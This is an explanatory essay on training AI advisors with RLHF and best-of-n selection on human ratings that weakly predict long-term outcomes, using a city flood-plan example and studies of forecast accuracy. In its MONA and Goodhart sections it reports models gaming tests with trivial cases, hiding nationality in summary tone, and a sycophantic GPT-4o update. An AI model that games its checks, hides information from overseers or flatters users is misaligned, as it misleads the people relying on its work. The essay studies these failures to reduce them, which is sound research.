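# Training AI advisors on human ratings that only weakly predict how the advice turns out

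## How an AI advisor is trained on ratings given before results are known

An AI advisor is an AI system that makes recommendations people may act on. Developers commonly train such systems on human judgment. People score the system's answers or pick the better of two, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Someone scoring a recipe can try it the same evening, but the results of advice about pensions or flood walls arrive years after the score, long after training has ended. How well the training works then depends on how well the early scores predict the later results, and where researchers have compared the two, the link is often weak.

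Suppose a city on a tidal river asks an AI advisor for a plan to defend it against floods over the next 20 years. The advisor proposes raising the embankment downtown, buying out the lowest-lying houses, restoring a marsh upstream and replacing the pumps in year eight. A panel of officials reads the plan this week and scores it from 0 to 10. The rating is this score, which people give to advice when they receive it, before anyone knows its results. The outcome is how well things go, by the city's own goals, once the city has acted on the plan. It includes deaths and damage avoided, money spent and whatever else the city cares about, and nobody can measure it in full until the 2040s.

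The advisor could have drafted many other plans. Its candidate pool is the range of advice it would produce before anyone selects or trains it on ratings. Suppose it drafts 1,000 flood plans from the same request. Each has a rating R, and each has an outcome V that would follow if the city adopted it. The outcome correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between those two columns of numbers:

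ρ = Cov(R, V) / (σ_R · σ_V)

Here σ_R and σ_V are the standard deviations of ratings and outcomes across the pool. At ρ = 1 the ratings rank the plans perfectly. At ρ = 0 ratings and outcomes have no linear relation, and below 0 the officials tend to prefer plans that would turn out worse. The square of ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that a linear prediction from ratings can explain, so at ρ = 0.3 it can explain 9%.

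The value of ρ depends on the pool of plans as well as on the officials. Absurd plans in the pool raise ρ, because anyone can give a low rating to a wall on the wrong bank. If all 1,000 plans are competent, only the hard distinctions remain, and ρ will probably be lower for the same officials. The city builds only one plan, so nobody sees how the other 999 would have turned out. Any estimate of ρ therefore has to come from simulation or from fields where many people acted on advice that somebody had rated.

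### From ratings to training

The simplest way to use ratings is best-of-n, which leaves the advisor itself unchanged. The advisor produces n candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. If four flood plans score 5.5, 7.0, 8.5 and 6.0, the city receives the third. In a closely related method, which Lambert calls rejection sampling in *Lecture 2*, the developer also collects the highest-rated candidates from many requests and trains the model to imitate them.

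The number n measures how hard the developer is selecting, and a standard formula converts it into a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. The divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as the new system produces more outputs that the old one would rarely have produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses log n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence of best-of-n from the original model. Choosing the best of 4 gives about 0.6 (in units called nats), the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Past the first few candidates, each further nat requires nearly three times as many plans.

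No panel of officials will read 60,000 flood plans. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and can score as many candidates as they like. The usual raw material is a set of pairwise choices: a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

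P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 1 means people are expected to prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In practice, the reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the advisor then answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the advisor more likely to give high-scoring kinds of answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first used roughly 10,000 examples to teach a base model to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on human comparisons, and finally optimized the instruction-following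 model against that reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Leading developers now run many more rounds of training and mix in other methods.

RLHF usually treats one request and one answer as a complete episode. An advisor that proposes a flood plan receives a score, and what happens to the river afterwards doesn't affect that score.

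The reward model is reliable only on answers something like those it was trained on, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The objective becomes

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets how much distance costs. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form: take the probability that the starting model gave to each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of two flood plans, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β = 1 the trained model favours the higher-scoring plan by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.25 the factor is about 55. A large β therefore keeps the advisor close to its candidate pool, and a small one lets it go wherever the reward is highest.

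The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. Gao and his coauthors tested this with a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment and labelled the training data for smaller reward models. They optimized language models against the smaller ones. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would, but at any given distance from the starting point, penalized models scored no higher on the gold model than unpenalized ones. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

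By 2026 some leading training recipes no longer included the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert cites the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and notes that rewards a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. No such test exists for a 20-year flood plan, so an AI that advises on one has to learn from somebody's judgment, and the older worry about straying too far from the starting point still applies.

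The judgment can also come directly from users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to validate nearly anything people told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the update had done well on offline benchmarks and that users in comparison tests had preferred it, although expert testers had said it "felt off".

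### Why reward approval instead of results

One reason to train on ratings is that they are available long before results are. A developer who wanted to reward the flood advisor for real results would have to wait until the 2040s for the first data point. A second reason is safety, and it would apply even if results arrived quickly.

Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. For each available action, such an agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give after considering the action at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about some result in the world. If its designers specify that result slightly wrongly, a capable agent has reason to pursue the wrong thing and to hide the discrepancy. Christiano argued that approval-direction fails more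 gently, since an overseer who rates carelessly would get a careless agent and could notice. He acknowledged that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by its own ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower. In chess, for example, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good. He also conceded that an agent maximizing approval might find actions that get high ratings only because the overseer does not understand them.

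*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and tested it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards, so an early action can earn credit by setting up a later one. MONA adjusts each action to increase only the reward for that action, which combines an immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All the long-range foresight therefore comes from the overseer.

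Suppose a developer trains the flood advisor in a simulator on 20 years of recorded flood damage. The advisor earns reward for anything that lowers the recorded figure, including an early recommendation to move the flood gauges to higher ground. Under MONA, it earns no reward for where the gauges will stand in year ten, so it recommends moving them only if the officials approve of the move now. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

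The experiments compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same feedback for both. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The data was built so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the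 nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

This is decent evidence that short-sighted training removes one kind of incentive, though only in small environments with two steps or a toy grid. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single actions that look good but are bad, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. The agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well, which for an advisor is an incentive to persuade. The researchers also expect MONA to reduce performance. The Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts in 2016 and later proved brilliant, would have been hard or impossible to learn under MONA because no overseer would have approved it in advance. For these reasons, and because present-day failures are still fairly limited, they do not recommend MONA for current systems.

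The researchers concede that the method is only as farsighted as its overseer, which is the limitation most relevant to advice. When they added noise to the approval signal on the toy grid to imitate an overseer with worse foresight, the short-sighted agent did the intended task less reliably. Letting it optimize further ahead restored its performance, but a longer horizon also lets the agent discover how to cheat. Some settings still produced good behaviour under heavy noise, so approval need not be perfect. Basing approval on observed results would provide better foresight but bring back some of the cheating.

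A 20-year flood plan scored in one sitting is an extreme case, because the whole plan is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and a panel probably cannot do that in a week for two decades of embankments and pumps. The approval design removes the advisor's incentive to tamper with the gauges, but it also means that training favours a plan that will work in 2045 over one that will fail only to the extent that the officials can tell them apart.

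### Four ways for a rating to fail as a target

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in the flood example.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A rating is the best forecast anyone could make from what is knowable now, plus the rater's error. The top-rated plan out of 1,000 therefore tends to be both good and overrated by the officials. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. In the simplest model of this kind, selection still improves the result, but by less than the scores imply.

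Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores are so far outside their usual range that they no longer relate to results as they do within it. Among ordinary flood plans, the more detailed ones may well be better engineered, but training an advisor to get the highest ratings may produce plans with 400 pages of detail and no better engineering.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. For example, careful engineers tend to draw good maps, so officials reasonably trust plans with good maps. But training an advisor to add maps to its plans does not make the walls in those plans any higher.

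Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. For example, a contractor who knows how the panel scores can write whatever will score well. An AI advisor can do the same without any intent if training has rewarded advice that exploits the raters' errors.

One argument against training long-range advisors on ratings is that ratings of such advice only weakly predict its outcomes, while training selects strongly for high ratings. The advice people receive will therefore be rated much higher than before, but its outcomes will improve little or get worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds both results in a simple model, depending on how often very large errors occur.

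Each step of the argument can fail. Officials may judge some kinds of plan quite well, or learn to with more time and help. A developer can choose a small enough n or a large enough β to avoid the strange plans that get the highest ratings. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because the correlation is weak but still positive, and a city that picks the best-rated of 1,000 plans could do noticeably better than one that picks at random.

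## How well ratings of advice and plans predict results

Measuring the outcome correlation ρ directly means carrying out every plan in a rated set, including the low-rated ones. No city could afford that for flood defences, but research projects cost much less, and an experiment on them is the closest thing to a direct measurement.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that other experts had already scored. In an earlier study, the team had gathered ideas for research on language models from human experts and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, and on average they preferred the AI's.

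For the follow-up, each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the AI. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code with a four-page paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

Participants might have improved bad ideas or carried out good ones poorly, so the researchers let them change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Participants in both groups made about three changes per project, and reviewers judged the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Random assignment also prevented anyone from favouring the ideas that had scored best, which would have distorted any estimate of ρ.

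After execution, scores fell much further for AI ideas than for human ideas. The average overall score went from 5.4 to 3.4 for AI ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for human ideas. On effectiveness, which measures how well a method performs against existing ones, AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1 while human ideas stayed at 4.8. Novelty and excitement followed the same pattern, and the difference between the AI and human drops was statistically significant on all four measures. Human ideas finished ahead on every measure, so choosing the AI ideas for their higher original scores would have brought no benefit. With only 43 projects, though, the human ideas' final leads could be due to chance.

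Scores fell partly because reviewers couldn't see from a proposal whether the method would work, and they often assumed it would. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict," and added that everything depended on the experiments. When they read finished papers, almost all of them considered the actual results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had raised before. Participants also couldn't carry out some AI ideas as proposed. Six called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the outputs, and participants used cheaper automatic evaluation instead. The researchers repeated the analysis without those six ideas and reached the same conclusions. The reviewers' limited view doesn't fully explain why AI ideas fell further either, since it applied equally to the human proposals.

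ρ depends on whether the ideas that scored higher before execution also scored higher afterward, and mostly they did not. A falling average does not by itself mean a low ρ. If every AI idea had lost exactly two points, ρ would have been 1. The table gives the correlation between the scores before and after execution, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Score | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
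|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.09 (−0.48 to 0.32) | 0.16 (−0.32 to 0.57) |
| Excitement | −0.32 (−0.64 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.27 to 0.60) |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.54) | 0.02 (−0.44 to 0.47) |
| Novelty | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.52 to 0.38) |

The correlations are those that Si and colleagues report. The intervals follow from a standard method, the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into

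z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a sample of n ideas, Fisher's z (a transformed correlation) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.22 for 24 ideas and 0.25 for 19. Converted back to a correlation, the 95% margin of error near zero is about ±0.4 with 24 ideas and ±0.45 with 19.

Every interval in the table includes zero, and all but one include 0.3. The exception is excitement about AI ideas, where reviewers seem to have been more excited about the ideas that turned out worse. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 24 would still produce a value that far from zero about one time in eight, and the table has eight entries. It is therefore too early to conclude that more exciting AI ideas turn out worse.

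Combining the two overall correlations, with more weight on the larger group, gives 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. This is decent evidence against a strong positive link between ratings and results, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a useless rating from a modestly useful one. A study would need about 85 ideas from one pool to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At 103 hours per idea, that is nearly 8,800 hours of expert work.

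The experiment differs from long-range advice in two other ways. All the ideas concerned prompting techniques that one person could test within three months, and the outcome measured was another panel's opinion of a short paper, not whether the research later helped anyone.

### Forecasts of what a policy will do

Economists have much more data on a related question, how well people predict the results of randomized trials. These trials measure a treatment effect, which is the difference in average results between people who received a treatment and similar people who did not. A forecast of that effect is like a rating because people make it before they know the results. Forecasters have predicted treatment effects noticeably better than reviewers have predicted how research ideas turn out.

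DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments, some involving money, would affect people's effort at a task. Across the treatments, the experts' average forecast correlated 0.77 with the actual results (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.92). The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or experience in the relevant field did no better than the rest.

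DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found similar results in a larger collection of studies. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite forecasts of their own studies. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with them. The average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect, although forecasters tended to expect effects larger than the real ones. Expertise in the field again made no difference to accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt conclude that researchers should average the forecasts of even a small crowd and shrink them toward realistic values.

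Optimism of this kind does not necessarily lower ρ. Forecasters who predict twice the true effect of every treatment still rank the treatments perfectly. A city could use such forecasts to choose between plans, though they would mislead it about whether to build anything. Optimism lowers ρ when it is stronger for some plans than for others, as it was for AI-generated research ideas compared with human ones.

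Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* comes closest to the pairwise choices that developers use to train a reward model. It used 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The interventions ranged from psychotherapy to soft-skills training, and the outcomes included consumption, employment and COVID-19 vaccination. 65% of individual experts correctly identified which of two policies would have the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

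That percentage converts roughly into a correlation. If forecasts and effects both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

Setting this to 0.65 gives a ρ of about 0.45. The bell-curve assumption is only approximate, but the conversion shows that a rater can be wrong about a third of the time and still have a fairly good ρ.

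### Why forecasts look better than ratings of ideas

Averaging accounts for some of the gap. Suppose each rater's scores have a correlation of ρ₁ with outcomes, and any two raters' scores have a correlation of c with each other. The average of k raters then has a correlation with outcomes of

ρ₁ · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If each rater's scores correlate 0.3 with results (ρ₁ = 0.3) and 0.25 with other raters' scores (c = 0.25), the average of ten raters' scores correlates 0.53 with results, and adding more raters can't raise this above 0.6. If the raters agree more with each other (c = 0.5), ten of them reach only 0.40, and the limit is 0.42. A crowd of 208 experts can therefore predict well even if each of them predicts poorly, as long as they make different mistakes.

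Raters sometimes make the same mistakes. In *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, researchers asked PhD students, faculty members and policy practitioners to forecast the effects of one intervention, and told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic, and the pilot result did not change their forecasts. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to it. Averaging ratings cannot remove an error that all raters share. A lack of averaging also cannot explain the whole gap between ratings and results, since the correlations for research ideas already used each idea's average score.

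The forecasters also answered a narrower question. Someone forecasting a trial predicts one quantity that the researchers have defined, such as the share of people who get vaccinated. An official who rates a flood plan has to guess how competently the contractors will work, predict deaths, damage, costs and the effect on house prices, and decide how much each outcome counts. The reviewers of research ideas had a similarly broad task, because an idea's overall score depended on whether it worked, how well somebody tested it and how much anyone cared about it.

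The correlation between forecasts and results also depends on how varied the candidates are. Projects on the prediction platform range from cash grants for small businesses in Iraq to small changes on a retailer's web page. When a pool is this varied, a forecaster can get a good correlation just by knowing which kinds of treatment tend to have large effects. An advisor's 1,000 plans for the same river differ much less, so the officials cannot rely on that general knowledge.

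Most importantly for long-range advice, many of these trials produce results soon. The platform lists trials on what repair shops charge to fix a laptop and how one campaign affects voter turnout. A few concern long-run effects, but a good record of predicting quick results is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for the 2040s.

### Trials with results five to ten years later

Bernard and Schoenegger tested longer-range forecasts in *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024). They recruited 511 experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public, and collected 25,980 forecasts of the short-run and long-run effects of seven randomized trials, each with results at least five years after treatment.

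The researchers avoided waiting a decade by using trials that were already well under way. Bernard described the method in a funding request, Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. Forecasters saw only early results from each trial, typically from around year two, and predicted later ones. The researchers expected to receive the results from years five to ten within months, so they could soon check forecasts made about eight years ahead. Bernard also explained that most forecasting research is about predicting what the world will be like in some future year, whereas forecasting a trial means predicting a treatment effect. A treatment effect is the difference an action makes, which is also what a person acting on advice needs to know.

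Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging forecasts helped, as it had in the shorter studies. Bernard and Schoenegger gave randomly chosen participants extra information about good forecasting practice, the intervention or the place where the trial happened, but found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy.

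On the researchers' main measure, experienced forecasters did somewhat better than academics. In an earlier analysis that Bernard summarized on Manifund, this advantage appeared only when the score covered the whole range of effects each person thought likely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their best guesses were from the results. Everyone was overconfident, but the forecasters less so. Their better sense of how unsure to be is useful to a city setting aside money for emergencies, but less useful for training an advisor on a single score per plan.

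These findings are discouraging, but accuracy is not the same as ρ. A person who predicts twice the real effect for every trial has a correlation of 1 but may still be less accurate than a benchmark that predicts a small effect every time. People might also fail to beat a benchmark because the benchmark itself ranks the treatments well. The tens of thousands of forecasts provide a lot of information about the forecasters, but they cover only seven interventions. With seven independent results, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.75.

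### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the first study discussed here in which an AI system advised people who then decided what to do. It reports a randomized trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model was given one of eight versions of its instructions. A control group discussed hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later.

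About 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said at the follow-up that they had taken the advice. Over 60% reported following advice even when it would have serious consequences or take a lot of effort. In the control group, where the chatbot also tended to offer suggestions, the figure was just under 60%.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked about a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (estimate −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than people who had not, but this was equally true in the control group. People ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

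The comparison measures the average effect of receiving advice, so it does not show that ρ is zero. If half of the advice helped and half did equal harm, the average effect would be zero even if people could tell the two halves apart perfectly. All the advice could also help a great deal while the ratings bore no relation to how much each piece helped. To estimate ρ, the researchers would have to check whether people who rated their advice more highly ended up better off, and allow for the possibility that cheerful people both give higher ratings and report higher well-being.

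Luettgau and colleagues compared participants' ratings of advice with whether they later followed it. Right after the conversation, participants rated the advice for concreteness, safety and value to themselves and others, and said how surprising it was and whether they intended to follow it. Intention strongly predicted whether they followed the advice, and surprise predicted it more weakly. The ratings of value didn't detectably improve the prediction. They may still predict behavior when intention is left out of the statistical model, because people presumably intend to follow advice that they consider valuable.

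*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another trial that compared immediate reactions with later results, this time over a month of conversations. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to chatbots that sought a relationship with them and others to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank as the conversations went on and did not lead to better psychological or social health. A developer who judged the chatbots by how people felt straight afterwards would have chosen the relationship-seeking version, with no lasting benefit to users. This finding is also about averages, so it shows that a quick measure can favour the wrong system, but not how often this happens.

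### Reasons a measured correlation can be too low

Studies of selected plans or people often underestimate ρ, because results usually exist only for the candidates somebody chose. A university sees the later grades of the applicants it admitted and never learns how the others would have done. The problem is called range restriction. If the relation between ratings and outcomes is a straight line with even scatter around it, and the spread of ratings among the selected candidates is u times the spread in the full pool, the correlation among the selected ones is

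u · ρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Suppose the correlation ρ between ratings and results is 0.5 across all 1,000 flood plans, and a study follows up only highly rated plans, whose ratings vary half as much as those of the full set. The study will find a correlation of about 0.28, even though the officials judge plans equally well in both cases.

The right correction depends on the pool the developer selects from. A correlation of 0.28 measured among only the best plans is too low for a developer selecting from all 1,000, but it is the right figure if the advisor's drafts are all already that similar in quality. In the research-idea experiment, random assignment kept ratings from influencing which ideas were tested. But all the ideas came from experts or from an agent asked for something feasible in three months, so the experiment's correlations apply only to pools of fairly competent ideas.

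A noisy measure of the outcome also moves the correlation toward zero. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the outcome measure's reliability.

In the research-idea experiment, the overall scores of the human projects had a standard deviation of 1.59 across all reviews. That spread includes both real differences between projects and disagreement about the same project. If disagreement made up three quarters of the variance, the average of four reviews would have a reliability of 0.57. The correlations with the projects' real quality would then be further from zero than the observed ones, at 0.21 rather than 0.16 for human ideas and −0.12 rather than −0.09 for AI ideas.

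Ratings contain noise too, but correcting for all of it would be wrong, because the advisor has to learn from the ratings people actually give. A reward model trained on thousands of judgments does average out some of the disagreement between raters. If the ratings had the same reliability of 0.57 and training removed all their noise, the 0.16 would rise to 0.28. These corrections matter less than the wide intervals that come from having only 24 and 19 ideas.

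Luck, the part of an outcome that nobody could have forecast, also keeps ρ below 1. Unlike disagreement among reviewers, luck is not a flaw in the measurement. If an unforeseeable storm destroys a good embankment, the city is worse off, and ρ should reflect that loss.

### The record beyond ten years

Past long-range forecasts may be of little help in judging 20-year plans. In a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

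Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts are precise, but the data needed to check them is lacking. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Muehlhauser's contractors found only two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so a person who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or very overconfident.

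Even a checkable forecast may have been easy, like predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To measure skill, a study has to compare forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, and most of the old exercises don't allow that comparison. Often nobody planned to check the predictions, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

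The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies avoid most of these problems, but they provide little evidence about very long horizons. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project concerned events one to six months ahead. In an earlier project, experts made forecasts for periods of up to 25 years, but only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005. The results labelled "long-term" mostly covered three to five years. People often cite these results as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined toward chance, but by less than he had expected. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023.

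Those questions, such as whether a country's defence spending will rise or which party will win an election, also differ from advice in the way Bernard described. A person can answer them well without being able to say what would change if the country acted differently. To judge a flood plan, the city needs to know how much damage the plan would prevent.

When a small panel rates competent plans with results due in months, a defensible range for ρ is about 0 to 0.4. The bottom is close to the combined estimate for research ideas, and the top is close to the upper end of that estimate's confidence interval after correcting for noisy reviews. The range is a judgment, and the research-idea experiment does not rule out a ρ somewhat below zero. Large crowds forecasting one well-defined effect can do considerably better, as the 0.77 result shows.

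Almost none of this evidence covers results over decades. The research projects took months, the chatbot trials took weeks, and the seven long-run trials stop at ten years and don't provide a usable estimate of ρ. Any estimate of ρ for a 20-year flood plan is therefore an extrapolation. ρ is probably lower for such a plan than for a three-month project, because luck and changes in how people live along the river have more time to affect the result. Some parts of the plan may still be easier to rate than a research idea, because engineers already know much about how high a wall must be to hold back a given flood.

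## What choosing the top-rated advice gains when ratings are noisy

An advisor can write thousands of candidate pieces of advice, and choosing the top-rated one can improve outcomes even when ρ, the correlation between ratings and outcomes, is only between 0 and 0.4. In the simplest statistical model, the expected gain is ρ multiplied by a number that depends only on how many candidates there are.

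### The selection formula

Suppose ratings and outcomes across the flood plans are jointly normal. Each follows a bell curve, and the outcomes of plans with the same rating scatter evenly around a straight line. If R and V are both in standard deviations above or below the pool's average, the outcome of any plan is

V = ρR + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

Here ε is everything about the outcome that the rating doesn't predict. It averages zero and is independent of the rating, so choosing a plan for its high rating has no effect on ε. Write m_n for the average highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. The top-rated of n plans has an average rating of m_n, so its average outcome is

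ρ · m_n

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the average gap between the highest and lowest draws as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The bell curve is symmetric, so m_n is half the gap, or 1.54 and 2.51. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers the formula

m_n ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

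which comes within 0.01 of the exact value, 3.85, for 10,000 draws. The table shows the average outcome of the top-rated plan, in standard deviations above the pool's average.

| | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the winner (m_n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Outcome if ρ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Outcome if ρ = 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Outcome if ρ = 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

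Suppose the amount of damage prevented varies across plans with a standard deviation of $40 million. At ρ = 0.2, the best-rated of 100 plans prevents $20 million more damage, on average, than a plan picked at random. It has about a 70% chance of beating the pool's average and about a 64% chance of beating one other plan drawn at random, but only about a 3% chance of being the best of the 100. A city that could identify the best plan would gain 2.51 standard deviations on average, or about $100 million, which is five times as much.

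Extra plans soon add little. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the gain at ρ = 0.2 from 0.50 to 0.77. If the city could instead double ρ to 0.4, it would get the same gain from 23 plans.

The model also covers RLHF with a KL penalty. If the reward r is in standard deviations, the ideal solution's factor of e^(r/β) moves the whole bell curve of ratings up by 1/β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). The average outcome therefore rises by

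ρ / β = ρ · √(2 · KL)

With β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, ratings rise by 2.5 standard deviations and outcomes by 0.50, about the same as choosing the top-rated of 100 candidates. Real training raises ratings less for the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reward-model scores eventually rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same score.

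### Luck and rater error

Two panels of officials can both have a ρ of 0.2 for opposite reasons. The difference is visible when ratings are on the same scale as outcomes, so that a rating of 2 means the officials expect a plan to do two standard deviations better than average.

Suppose first that the officials make no errors. Each rating is the best possible forecast, but storms and other unforeseeable events determine most of what happens to the river. The ratings then have a variance of 0.04, and luck contributes the other 0.96 of the variance in outcomes. The ratings' standard deviation and their correlation with outcomes are both 0.2.

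Now suppose there is no luck, so a perfect forecaster could work out exactly how each plan would turn out. But each official's rating is the true outcome plus an independent error with a variance of 24. Ratings then have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, so ρ is 1/5, again 0.2.

| Best of 100 plans | Luck only | Rater error only |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the winner | 0.50 | 12.5 |
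| Average outcome of the winner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average disappointment | 0 | 12.0 |
| Highest ρ that better raters could reach | 0.2 | 1 |

The city gets the same flood protection either way, but only rater error causes disappointment. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues describe selection in such a model as raising both the true goal and the noise, in proportion to their variances. When error has a variance of 24 and outcomes have a variance of 1, each extra point of rating brings 0.04 points of outcome and 0.96 points of error.

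Rater error can also be reduced. Using more skilled raters, giving them more time or averaging several people's scores could each lower its variance. Cutting the variance from 24 to 5.25 would double ρ to 0.4 and so double the city's gain. If luck is the only problem, none of these changes would help, because the ratings already reflect everything that could be known in advance.

An advisor can also learn to exploit officials' rating errors. If officials overrate plans with confident cost figures, training on their ratings rewards the advisor for including such figures. If officials rated every plan as well as anyone could, the advisor would have no such errors to exploit, however unpredictable the river was.

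Real panels face both problems, and ρ is then the product of two correlations:

ρ = (correlation of the best possible forecast with outcomes) × (correlation of ratings with the best possible forecast)

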